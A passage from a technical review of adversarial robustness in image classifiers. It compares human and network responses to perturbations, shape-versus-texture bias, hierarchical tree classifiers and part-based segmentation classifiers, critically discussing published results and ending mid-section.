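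Neither paper contains much about perturbations too small to notice. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher the usual form of attack, faint noise spread over every pixel.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether perturbations change what people see. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blur of peripheral vision, then designed each perturbation to fool all ten. The perturbation limit was 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, some images carried the same perturbation upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but hardly affects a network.

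Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down controls. The perturbations also influenced people when neither label was correct. When shown an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", viewers who had to choose between cat and dog picked "dog" more often than chance. But with unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object.

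Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller budgets. In one experiment, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, each perturbed towards a different label. They were asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. At a budget of 2/255, they chose the version perturbed towards the label in question on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network not used to design the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The effect on people was statistically reliable but tiny, and they made few mistakes when asked to label single images, even at 16/255.

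Perturbations designed on adversarially trained networks affect people much more than those designed on ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick one of nine animal categories. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations designed on an ordinary network barely changed the answers, while those designed on an adversarially trained network made people miss the original category about 90% of the time. When these perturbations targeted a particular wrong category, people reported it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, this budget allows each to change by about 20 steps out of 255, which is enough to add recognisable features of another animal. Even so, to be misled equally often, people needed a perturbation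 only about twice as large as a comparable robust network did.

Some perturbations that count as small carry obvious meaning. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) gives the example of a line drawing of a parachute laid over an unrelated photograph. It argues that a system aligned with human vision should not resist every small perturbation, because people do not.

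All these experiments may also overstate human robustness, because the perturbations were designed on networks and nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain. Reznik and colleagues tested classifiers on images that were each designed to make two robust classifiers disagree, rather than on small changes to photographs. A classifier's choices matched people's only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images aimed at it, which is no better than chance, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images aimed at other classifiers. An attack aimed directly at a person might likewise reveal weaknesses that attacks designed on networks miss.

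People still resist the faint perturbations that fool ordinary networks, but recognising objects by their parts is only one possible reason. Zhou and Firestone note that the eye may fail to resolve these perturbations, and that some are too small for a monitor to display. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that the brain's feedback connections help. Most image classifiers lack such connections, and in a brief glimpse they have little time to act. Veerabadran and colleagues add that people learn from richer experience, use vision for many tasks and perceive scenes in three dimensions. None of the experiments varied how well viewers could make out an object's parts, so they cannot show that recognising parts protects people.

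### Shape, texture and robustness

Another version of the argument is that networks are fragile because they rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and recorded which of the two labels people and networks chose. Their measure, shape bias, leaves out all other answers:

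shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

In a test using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in about 96% of the answers that matched either one. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so in about 22%. Training the network on pictures with misleading textures raised its share to about 81% and improved its accuracy under several kinds of image noise. If adversarial perturbations mainly exploit texture, teaching a network the shapes of parts such as heads and wings might make it harder to attack.

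Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the diagnosis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% after they smoothed away texture, and 83% after they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The network relied little on the overall arrangement and much more on the local shapes that the finer grid destroyed. An ordinary network may therefore already depend on part-sized pieces of shape, and it is still easy to attack.

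Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape-bias measure. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%, so the score can rise just because texture recognition has sharply declined. They built a new test that shows shape and texture in separate images and ranks the correct label among all the model's possible answers. On the older test, 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 appeared to favour shape much more than an ordinary one. On the new test, they showed no significant change in preference and no increase in the use of either cue. Adversarial training evidently makes a network robust without making it better at recognising shapes.

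It also seems that a model can prefer shape without being robust. In the same study, Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version they tested of two large models, OpenCLIP (trained on captioned images) and DINOv2 (trained on unlabelled images). They did not attack these models, but Christian Schlarmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that attacks with a budget of 4/255 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CLIP model, the design that OpenCLIP reproduces, to about zero. Together, the results are good evidence that a preference for shape is not enough for robustness, but the evidence is indirect because they come from different experiments on different versions of the model.

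A broader survey, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025), found contrary evidence. It ran AutoAttack on 118 networks with perturbations of up to 1/255 and compared the results with 106 measures, many of them of similarity to human or animal vision. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, but scores on the older shape-against-texture tests had some of the strongest positive correlations with it. Adversarial training raises both robust accuracy and scores on those tests, so any adversarially trained networks among the 118 would contribute to the correlation. The correlation therefore does not show that using shape protects a network.

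### Which ingredient makes errors more human

Li and colleagues tested the effects of part labels and adversarial training separately. They trained versions of the same network with and without each, then compared their answers with people's on distorted images. Their key measure, error consistency, asks whether a model and a person get the same images wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict:

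κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A person and a model agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If the person is right on 90% of images and the model on 80%, and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74. An observed agreement of 0.805 would then give an error consistency of 0.25.

| Training | Accuracy gap with people | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
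|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.665 | 0.195 |
| Part labels only | 0.081 | 0.668 | 0.204 |
| Adversarial training only | 0.069 | 0.676 | 0.252 |
| Both | 0.069 | 0.679 | 0.261 |

Adversarial training raised error consistency by 0.057, and part labels raised it by 0.009 with or without adversarial training. Most of the improvement therefore came from adversarial training, which does not involve parts. Li and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller gain could be due to chance, although it is the same size in both comparisons. Their network uses part labels only during training and classifies new images without producing any parts, so its more human-like errors do not show that it reasons by parts, although they interpret the results as support for part-based reasoning.

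Adversarially trained classifiers also often disagree with people. Reznik and colleagues found that, on images that all ten of their viewers had labelled the same way, the robust classifiers those images targeted matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. Among 17 other robust classifiers, they found no significant relationship between robust accuracy under PGD and agreement with people. Checking whether a part-based classifier makes human-like errors is therefore a poor substitute for attacking it directly.

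## Narrowing the label in stages with a tree of classifiers

The simplest part-based classifier to attack and measure is a tree, in which one classifier picks a group of labels and another picks a label from that group. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) starts from an invariant, a property that an attacker supposedly cannot change without making people see a different object, such as the shape of a road sign. The invariant splits the labels into groups that do not overlap. German road signs, for example, fall into five groups: circles, triangles, inverted triangles, octagons and rectangles. An intermediate classifier, called the root in a two-level tree, picks the group, and only that group's leaf classifier then runs on the image to pick the label.

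The leaf is an ordinary network that sees the whole image. The signs for 30 and 50 km/h are both circles, so the leaf has to tell them apart from the pixels, as a flat classifier would. The root, unlike the leaf, has to be hard to fool. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest either training it to be robust or giving it an input that the attacker cannot easily change.

### Fewer rivals and a wider margin

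This design has two claimed benefits. An attacker who cannot fool the root classifier cannot turn a Stop sign into a speed-limit sign, because the leaf classifier for octagons has no speed-limit label. Each leaf classifier also has fewer labels to distinguish, which can widen the margin between the correct label and its strongest rival. If the scores stay fixed, removing rivals never narrows this margin.

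Randomised smoothing turns this margin into a guarantee. If the correct label wins a share p_A of the votes on noisy copies and the runner-up wins p_B, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The simpler formula, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), assumes that all the other votes go to a single label. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a classifier labels 70% of the noisy copies "50 km/h", 20% "yield" and 5% "30 km/h". This formula gives a radius of 0.26, and using the runner-up's actual share of 20% raises it to 0.34. If the root has already ruled out "yield", which is an inverted triangle, the runner-up is "30 km/h" and the radius rises to 0.54.

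That increase does not require a tree. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) certifies a flat classifier against only costly mistakes, such as labelling a malignant tumour benign. It proves that the certified radius never shrinks when fewer labels count as costly. In the road-sign example, the extra 0.20 likewise comes from no longer requiring the leaf to rule out "yield". The root has to rule it out instead, so the whole system gains only if the root separates shapes better than the flat classifier did.

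### The least robust classifier sets the limit

Chandrasekaran and colleagues derive a bound for the whole tree by listing the attacker's options. The attacker can make the root pick another group, or can leave the group alone and make the leaf pick another label. Fooling the leaf while leaving the group alone is at least as hard as fooling the leaf with no such condition. If ρ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's output on a given image, then

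ρ_tree ≥ min(ρ_root, ρ_leaf)

When the groups do not overlap, the two sides are equal. A perturbation that changes the group also changes the label, since no label belongs to two groups. A perturbation that fools the leaf changes the label whether or not it changes the group. The tree is therefore exactly as robust as the weaker of the two classifiers that handle the image. This is another case of the composition theorem, and again every component has to be robust.

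Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that, with enough invariants, each leaf would have only one label and no perturbation could change its answer. All the tree's robustness would then depend on the intermediate classifiers. A certificate for a leaf does not cover the classifiers above it, so it does not certify the whole tree. On CIFAR-10, they smoothed the leaves with σ = 0.5 and found that the average certified radius rose from 0.927 to 1.094 for vehicles and from 0.722 to 0.778 for animals. But they had trained the root adversarially and had no certificate for it, so these figures hold only if the root picks the right group.

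### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

To choose the groups for CIFAR-10, they looked at which classes an adversarially trained network confused, and split the ten labels into four vehicles and six animals. They trained all three classifiers adversarially and attacked them using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They attacked the root first, then the leaf on every image that the root still classified correctly. Attacking the two separately misses no successful attacks as long as PGD finds the best perturbation for each, because fooling either one makes the final label wrong.

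| Classifier | Number of labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root (vehicle or animal) | 2 | 96.6% | 84.3% |
| Vehicle leaf | 4 | 93.5% | 69.0% |
| Animal leaf | 6 | 80.7% | 40.8% |
| Whole tree | 10 | 85.4% | 45.5% |
| Flat classifier | 10 | 83.7% | 38.8% |

The tree beat the flat classifier by 6.7 points without losing clean accuracy. Most of its failures come from the animals, which the root does nothing to separate from one another. With a perfect root, the two leaves would average 52.1%, so the root's own failures cost another 6.6 points. (Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report 59.1% against an attacker who may attack only the animal leaf, but a real attacker has no reason to spare the root.)

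However, the flat classifier was a weak baseline. The published benchmark for the same fast version of adversarial training was 44.7%, less than a percentage point below the tree, and Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% for the standard version in 2018. The tree also uses three networks, while the flat classifier uses one of the same design, so some of the tree's advantage may come from extra capacity.

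The MNIST result is weak evidence for or against the tree, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues give two different figures for the flat classifier's robust accuracy. They report a fall from 87.1% with the flat classifier to 84.7% with the tree, but their appendix gives the flat classifier only 82.4%, which would turn a loss of 2.4 points into a gain of 2.3. They found the groups by clustering a network's internal activity, which put 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in one group and the other four digits in a second. They suggest that this grouping was a poor one.

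### Road signs with a second sensor

In the road-sign study, the root classifier used LiDAR scans rather than camera images. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses, so it records a sign's shape but not its colour or lettering. Chandrasekaran and colleagues spent about 40 hours cropping and labelling 3,138 examples of signs from a driving dataset with both camera images and LiDAR scans. The root identified the shape correctly on 98.0% of test scans. Smoothed classifiers then used the camera image to identify the exact sign. In tests with real signs, even large stickers did not change the LiDAR reading.

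At σ = 0.25, the average certified radius rose only slightly, from 1.083 to 1.090 for circular signs and from 1.107 to 1.127 for triangular ones. For circular signs, the runner-up class was usually another circular sign, so ruling out other shapes made little difference. Certified accuracy rose more, from 77.7% to 79.3% for circular signs and from 71.6% to 76.5% for triangular ones. Across all signs, however, Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the tree and the flat classifier "comparable".

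Any protection comes almost entirely from the second sensor, LiDAR. An attacker who can change only the camera image cannot affect the root, so the root is perfectly robust by assumption. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that leaves trained separately on each shape had a smaller certified radius on many images, so they used the flat classifier instead and removed the labels with the wrong shape. Eykholt and Prakash had proposed the same filter a year earlier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore compared a camera classifier assisted by LiDAR with one that had no such help, which cannot show that a tree is better than a flat design with the same two sensors.

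Chandrasekaran and colleagues fooled the LiDAR shape classifier by perturbing the measured points directly, making it report a triangle in 98% of attempts and a circle in 91%. They estimated that reproducing these attacks on a real sign would change its depth by at most 1.2 centimetres for the triangle and 3.1 centimetres for the circle. They judged that people might notice such changes and excluded them from the threat model.

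They also tested a tree with a single input, using voice recordings from 1,172 speakers. A smoothed root classified the speaker as male or female, and the leaf identified the person. At σ = 0.025, the average certified radius for women rose from 0.123 to 0.255, which is ten times σ. Randomised smoothing cannot reach such a radius by sampling, because even with a billion noisy copies per recording, statistical uncertainty would limit it to about six times σ. The larger radius is therefore unlikely to be a true guarantee.

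### When some mistakes matter more than others

Keeping the attacker inside a group is useful if mistakes within a group do less harm than mistakes between groups. For a self-driving car, mistaking a bus for a pickup truck matters less than mistaking a pedestrian for a car. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) made preventing mistakes between groups a separate goal. They define a hierarchical adversarial example as an image perturbed so that the classifier's label changes from the correct one to one in a different coarse class, such as from "dog" to "truck".

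Ordinary attacks are a poor test of this kind of robustness because they tend to change the label to a similar one. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examined 115,695 adversarial images that fooled models other than the one they were designed on. Of the mammal images, 84.0% were misclassified as other mammals, although mammals make up only 218 of the 1,000 classes. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where 76% to 80% of the images that PGD caused to be misclassified stayed within the correct coarse class, vehicle or animal.

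They therefore built a worst-case attack that targets each label outside the correct coarse class in turn and stops when one succeeds. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels in 20 coarse classes, this can take 95 attacks on one image. They trained one flat network with an extra penalty for choosing the wrong coarse class. It kept the right coarse class on 87.4% of CIFAR-10 images under ordinary PGD, but on only 22.3% under the worst-case attack. The same network trained without the penalty kept the right coarse class on 77.4% of images under the worst-case attack.

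Their defence trains one network on the coarse classes z and a separate network on the labels y within each class, all adversarially. It then multiplies the probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

Unlike the tree of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, this design never commits to a group. Suppose the coarse network gives 55% to animals and 45% to vehicles. If the animal network is split evenly between cat and dog while the vehicle network gives 90% to truck, then truck wins with a score of 0.405 (0.45 × 0.9), against 0.275 (0.55 × 0.5) each for cat and dog. An attacker can exploit this by attacking several networks at once. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained version resisted attack on 30.0% of images when only the coarse network was targeted, but on only 24.4% when the whole system was.

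The table compares flat and separate networks, both with standard adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of images that the worst-case attack could not push into another coarse class.

| Dataset | Design | Clean accuracy | Resisted worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flat | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate networks | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| 25 classes from CIFAR-100 | Flat | 62.0% | 42.2% |
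| 25 classes from CIFAR-100 | Separate networks | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Flat | 58.6% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Separate networks | 48.5% | 24.4% |

On the two smaller datasets, the design lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points and improved protection against coarse mistakes by 7 to 10 points. On the full CIFAR-100, it lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and improved protection by only 0.4 points, which amounts to four images because Ma and colleagues ran that attack on only 1,000. With TRADES in place of standard adversarial training, the gain on CIFAR-10 shrank to 1.5 points.

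The CIFAR-10 experiment also bears on the earlier result of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, because it uses the same split into vehicles and animals. Ma and colleagues found that, under ordinary PGD and counting only exactly correct labels, separate networks scored 43.8% and the flat network 47.7%. The separate networks had about 15 million weights in total, against 21 million for the flat network, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the earlier improvement in ordinary robust accuracy disappeared against a stronger flat baseline.

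A tree of labels with many levels allows a finer measure of harm than whether the coarse class is correct. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) used iNaturalist-H, a set of photographs of 1,010 species arranged by kingdom, phylum, class, order, family and genus. They defined the severity of a mistake as the height in the tree of the lowest group that contains both the true and the predicted species. Confusing a plant with an animal is therefore much more severe than confusing two species of the same genus.

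They also designed attacks meant to cause severe mistakes. One adds up the evidence for all species in a group and alters the image to move it out of that group. It succeeded less often than PGD, but when it did succeed, the mistakes were on average 0.86 to 1.67 levels more severe. An attacker may therefore have to accept fewer mistakes to cause more severe ones.

Their average severity is hard to interpret because it includes mistakes that the classifier makes without any attack. One adversarially trained network labelled 29.6% of images correctly when they were clean and 11.1% under PGD, so about four-fifths of the mistakes in its average would have occurred without the attack. Even without an attacker, a hierarchy can change the kind of mistakes a classifier makes without changing how many it makes. On photographs of aircraft, *H$^2$EDL* (2026) found that 46.2% of a hierarchical classifier's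 errors named the correct manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for a flat classifier of about the same accuracy.

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also uses a hierarchy to certify a broader label when the exact one cannot be certified. The classifier labels each part of a street scene, and its votes on noisy copies of the image often split between related labels. If half the votes are for "person" and 40% are for "rider", neither label may reach the required share, and the standard method gives no answer. The hierarchical method can add the votes together and certify "human". This works with an existing flat model, but the guarantee is less informative, so its certified accuracy is not directly comparable with that of a method that certifies only exact labels.

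### Attacking either stage

An attacker who knows the structure of a tree can choose which stage to attack. Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, tested this on 393 ImageNet classes in eight groups, including birds, dogs, vehicles and clothes. The coarse classifier was 96% accurate and the fine ones 78% to 90%, and none had a defence against attacks. The researchers designed one kind of attack to change the group and another to change only the label within it, which a check on the group alone would not reveal.

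Their own method maps the pixels that contributed most to a decision, then perturbs the image so that the decision relies more on other pixels. In one example, the coarse classifier's decision came to rely on the person inside a car instead of the car itself, and the prediction changed from "vehicle" to "clothes". The method fooled the coarse stage on 87% to 99% of images, depending on the budget, and the fine stage on 99% to 100%. Adapted versions of PGD and DeepFool, an older attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, fooled the coarse stage every time.

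The results support one premise of the tree, that groups are harder to confuse than individual labels. On average, DeepFool had to perturb an image by 0.45% of its ℓ2 norm to change the group, and by 0.20% to change the label within it. Both perturbations are tiny, so dividing the decision into stages offers little protection without robust training.

### Using the hierarchy only in training

Training the root on group labels alone may make it less accurate and more vulnerable to attack. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) reviews evidence that networks separate coarse classes more accurately when they learn from finer labels, and *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes research linking coarse labels to adversarial vulnerability. Li and colleagues' *Feature Averaging* experiments on CIFAR-10 also favour finer labels. A designer could instead train one network on the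 fine labels and add up its probabilities within each group. However, Ma and colleagues' separate coarse network did better than this under the worst-case attack on the smaller datasets, so adversarial training may remove the disadvantage of coarse labels.

Another option is to use the hierarchy during training and keep a flat classifier for the final decision. Jeanneret and colleagues trained a network adversarially on the broadest groups first, then moved down the tree in steps, starting each subgroup with its parent group's weights. With other settings held fixed, robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 rose from 11.1% to 12.2%, clean accuracy rose from 29.6% to 34.1%, and average severity fell from 3.25 to 3.01. Across all their attacks and budgets, robust accuracy rose by an average of 1.85 points.

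In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. They found that earlier robust versions of CLIP, trained against attacks on specific labels such as "horse", did poorly when an attack targeted parent labels such as "equine". Perturbations designed against the parent labels often made the models get the specific labels wrong too.

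The attack that Dong and colleagues use in training raises the error at several levels of the tree at once, with the most weight on the specific labels. Their model also represents labels as points in a hyperbolic space, where the available space grows rapidly with distance from the centre. General labels lie nearer the centre and specific ones nearer the edge, which leaves more space between easily confused labels. Because people can group the same labels in different ways, they also trained the model on up to five trees together.

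They measured average robust accuracy on 15 datasets under 20-step PGD at a budget of only 1/255. Ordinary CLIP scored 7.2%, the best earlier method without a hierarchy scored 43.9%, and their method scored 44.3% with one tree and 45.4% with five. Under AutoAttack, the best earlier method scored 42.2% and their method with one tree scored 42.7%. Nearly all the robustness therefore came from adversarial training, and the hierarchy added about 0.5 to 1.5 points.

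## Classifying from a map of segmented parts

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2023) introduces a classifier that has to find an object's parts before it chooses a label, whereas a tree of classifiers narrows down the label without detecting any parts. The first stage, a network called the segmenter, assigns every pixel to a named part or to the background. The second stage is a tiny classifier whose only input is this part map, so an attacker can change the label only by changing the map.

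Each part belongs to one class, unlike a feature such as the colour red, which Stop and Yield signs share. The map therefore has separate entries for a quadruped's head and a reptile's head. To name a part, the segmenter has to identify the kind of object it belongs to, which is most of the original classification problem.

### From pixels to parts to a label

The segmenter is DeepLabv3+, a standard network built on ResNet-50. For K parts, it gives each pixel K + 1 scores, one per part and one for the background. Sitawarin and colleagues tried several ways of passing these scores to the second stage and focused on two.

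The downsampled version converts each pixel's scores into probabilities that add up to one, so an attacker can't give a few pixels scores large enough to outweigh all the others. It then divides the image into a 4-by-4 grid and averages the probabilities within each cell, leaving 16 numbers per part. A network with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers turns these into a label.

The bounding-box version keeps only five numbers per part. One is a confidence score, the part's average score over the pixels that look like foreground. Two give the position of the part's centre and two give its spread, vertically and horizontally. If pᵢ(h) is the share of part i's total probability that falls in row h, the vertical centre and spread are

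cᵢ = Σ over h of pᵢ(h) · h

σᵢ = √( Σ over h of pᵢ(h) · (h − cᵢ)² )

The centre and spread are a mean and a standard deviation. If a quarter of a wing lies in row 40, half in row 50 and a quarter in row 60, its centre is row 50 and its spread is about 7 rows. The same calculation on columns gives the horizontal centre and spread. The Cityscapes task has nine parts, so this version reduces an image of 150,528 values to 45 numbers before choosing a label.

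Every step in both versions has a usable gradient, so standard attacks can follow it from the label back to the pixels. An ordinary bounding box depends on hard decisions about which pixels belong to a part, which would stall PGD, but the averages used here avoid those decisions. ROCK, another part-based classifier of the same period, has a step that blocks the gradient. The downsampled and bounding-box classifiers have about 26.7 million weights, compared with 25.6 million for the flat ResNet-50 baseline, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain any advantage.

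### Training both stages together

The two stages train as a single network on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − w) · L_cls(x*, y) + w · L_seg(x*, M)

L_cls is the cross-entropy loss on the label y, and L_seg is the average cross-entropy loss over the pixels of the correct part map M. The weight w, between 0 and 1, balances the two. The perturbed image x* comes from 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and only the classification loss as its objective. The segmenter therefore learns to predict the correct map on images perturbed to change the label.

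A second set of models uses TRADES, which adds a penalty for any difference between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images:

L = (1 − w) · L_cls(x, y) + w · L_seg(x*, M) + β · KL(f(x), f(x*))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. All the networks, including the flat ones, were trained first on unperturbed images for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) and then adversarially for another 50.

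Few image collections have part labels, so Sitawarin and colleagues adapted three. Part-ImageNet has 24,095 photographs from 158 ImageNet classes, grouped into 11 broader classes such as quadruped, biped and reptile, with two to five labelled parts per object. The researchers cropped 29,728 people and vehicles from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, and the classifier only had to tell people from vehicles. They also kept 3,662 images of aeroplanes, birds, cars, cats and dogs from PASCAL-Part. All three tasks are much coarser than ordinary ImageNet classification.

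### Results under AutoAttack

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Classifier | Part-ImageNet | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Flat | 74.7% / 37.7% | 79.5% / 68.4% | 47.1% / 37.8% |
| PGD | Downsampled | 85.6% / 39.4% | 94.8% / 70.2% | 49.6% / 38.5% |
| PGD | Bounding-box | 86.5% / 39.2% | 94.2% / 69.9% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
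| TRADES | Flat | 90.6% / 7.7% | 96.7% / 52.5% | 80.2% / 12.6% |
| TRADES | Downsampled | 90.9% / 19.8% | 97.1% / 62.5% | 83.1% / 29.9% |
| TRADES | Bounding-box | 90.8% / 24.1% | 97.1% / 63.0% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

With PGD training, the part-based classifiers gained only 0.7 to 1.8 points of robust accuracy but up to 15 points of clean accuracy. When Sitawarin and colleagues used TRADES and compared models with similar clean accuracy, the part-based classifiers gained 10 to 17 points of robust accuracy.

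The smallest gains may be noise. Training used about 20,000 of the Part-ImageNet photographs, leaving at most about 4,000 for testing, so each robust accuracy near 40% has a standard error of at least 0.8 points. The Cityscapes test was also weaker than the others because it had only two labels, and one of AutoAttack's losses needs at least four. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore had to drop the version of PGD that uses this loss, which is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores.

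### One trade-off curve, read in two directions

The gains of 2 points and 12 points are two measurements of the same gap between part-based and flat classifiers. Each value of β gives a model with its own clean and robust accuracy, and plotting these accuracies against each other traces a curve. The curve for part-based classifiers lies above and to the right of the curve for flat ones. The size of the gain depends on where and in which direction one measures the distance between the curves.

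The next table pairs flat and downsampled models from the TRADES runs on Part-ImageNet that have nearly the same clean accuracy.

| Clean accuracy, flat / downsampled | Robust accuracy, flat | Robust accuracy, downsampled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.6% / 90.9% | 7.7% | 19.8% | 12.1 |
| 88.7% / 88.7% | 18.2% | 33.0% | 14.8 |
| 85.4% / 85.3% | 27.5% | 37.2% | 9.7 |
| 83.4% / 83.4% | 31.2% | 38.0% | 6.8 |

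The curves are steep at the top of the table. The flat network can raise its robust accuracy from 1.2% to 18.2% by giving up 2.9 points of clean accuracy, so a small advantage in clean accuracy looks like a large advantage in robustness. A flat network could match the 19.8% robust accuracy of the downsampled model in the first row by lowering its clean accuracy to about 88.4%, so that model's 12-point lead in robust accuracy is equivalent to a 2.5-point lead in clean accuracy. PGD training puts both kinds of model at the other end, where the curves are nearly flat and giving up more clean accuracy adds little robustness. The same sort of gap appears there almost entirely as a difference in clean accuracy.

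The large gains also occur where neither classifier is very robust. A robust accuracy of 19.8% is much better than 7.7%, but the better classifier still misclassifies about four out of five images under attack.

TRADES may also have worked poorly for the flat network. Trained with TRADES at β = 2, the flat network had 74.4% clean and 30.5% robust accuracy, while PGD training gave it 37.7% robust accuracy at almost the same clean accuracy. The downsampled model did nearly as well with TRADES as with PGD. Some of the difference in the second table may therefore come from the training method.

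Under PGD training, the part-based model and the flat network have nearly equal robust accuracy partly because of how Sitawarin and colleagues chose which model to report. They trained part-based models with nine values of w and reported one whose robust accuracy was comparable to the flat network's. A larger w tended to improve clean accuracy and reduce robust accuracy, though they call this trend vague. Reporting a model with a different w might have shown a slightly larger gain in robust accuracy and a smaller gain in clean accuracy, but the highest robust accuracy they tabulate for this backbone and training set is 40.0%.

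### What the part labels contribute

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the design, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same two-stage network without the segmentation loss. The map then doesn't have to show parts, and its channels can carry any information that helps classification. They also tried labels that take less work to produce. All the results below are for Part-ImageNet with PGD training, and the part-based models are downsampled unless marked otherwise in the table.

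| Labels used in training, besides the class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, flat network | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| None, two-stage network | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Mask of the whole object | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Centre of each part (bounding-box version) | 82.6% | 39.7% |
| Box around each part | 84.1% | 39.7% |
| Exact outline of each part | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Exact outlines for 10% of images | 78.7% | 38.9% |
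| The same, with machine-made outlines for the rest | 84.9% | 39.8% |

Part labels raised clean accuracy by 8.7 points and left robust accuracy unchanged. Similarly, in the bounding-box version, clean accuracy rose from 78.1% to 86.5% while robust accuracy slipped from 39.9% to 39.2%. In effect, an attacker could undo all of the improvement. Among images that the downsampled model classified correctly, the share that survived the attack was 51% without part labels and 46% with them.

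Part labels may still help robustness, because a designer could trade the extra clean accuracy for robust accuracy by moving along the trade-off curve. Sitawarin and colleagues did not run the TRADES comparison without part labels, so their results don't show how much the labels help at matched clean accuracy. At the robust end of the curve, however, the labels made no measurable difference to robust accuracy.

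A mask of the whole object, with no division into head or wings, provided 6.6 points of the 8.7-point gain, so most of the benefit may come from showing the network which pixels belong to the object. A flat EfficientNet-B4, which has a different design from ResNet-50 but is about the same size, scored 83.1% clean and 37.1% robust without part labels. This closed most of the clean-accuracy gap between the flat and part-based ResNet-50. The part-based EfficientNet-B4 still did better, at 88.4% and 41.4%.

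Precise outlines mattered more on PASCAL-Part, the smallest dataset. In a separate comparison, using different models from the main results, exact outlines gave 77.3% clean and 34.5% robust accuracy, boxes 66.2% and 33.5%, centres 62.9% and 33.5%, and the flat network 54.0% and 29.1%. The exact-outline model here has 4 points less robust accuracy than the main downsampled model but almost 28 points more clean accuracy, so the results depend heavily on the point chosen along the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy.

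Outlining parts by hand is slow, so the result with machine-made outlines is the most useful in practice. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a segmenter on about 2,000 labelled images and used it to draw part maps for the other 18,000 images. A classifier trained with these maps was about as good as one trained on 20,000 hand-drawn maps. They then doubled the training set with more ImageNet photographs, still using only 2,000 hand-drawn maps. The part-based model reached 87.1% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy, compared with 77.7% and 41.9% for the flat network. Doubling the number of photographs raised the flat network's robust accuracy by 4.2 points, more than adding parts did at either training-set size.

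### Whether the label has to come from the map

The argument for the design is that the label depends only on the parts, their sizes and their positions. Three of the variants that Sitawarin and colleagues tested cast doubt on this.
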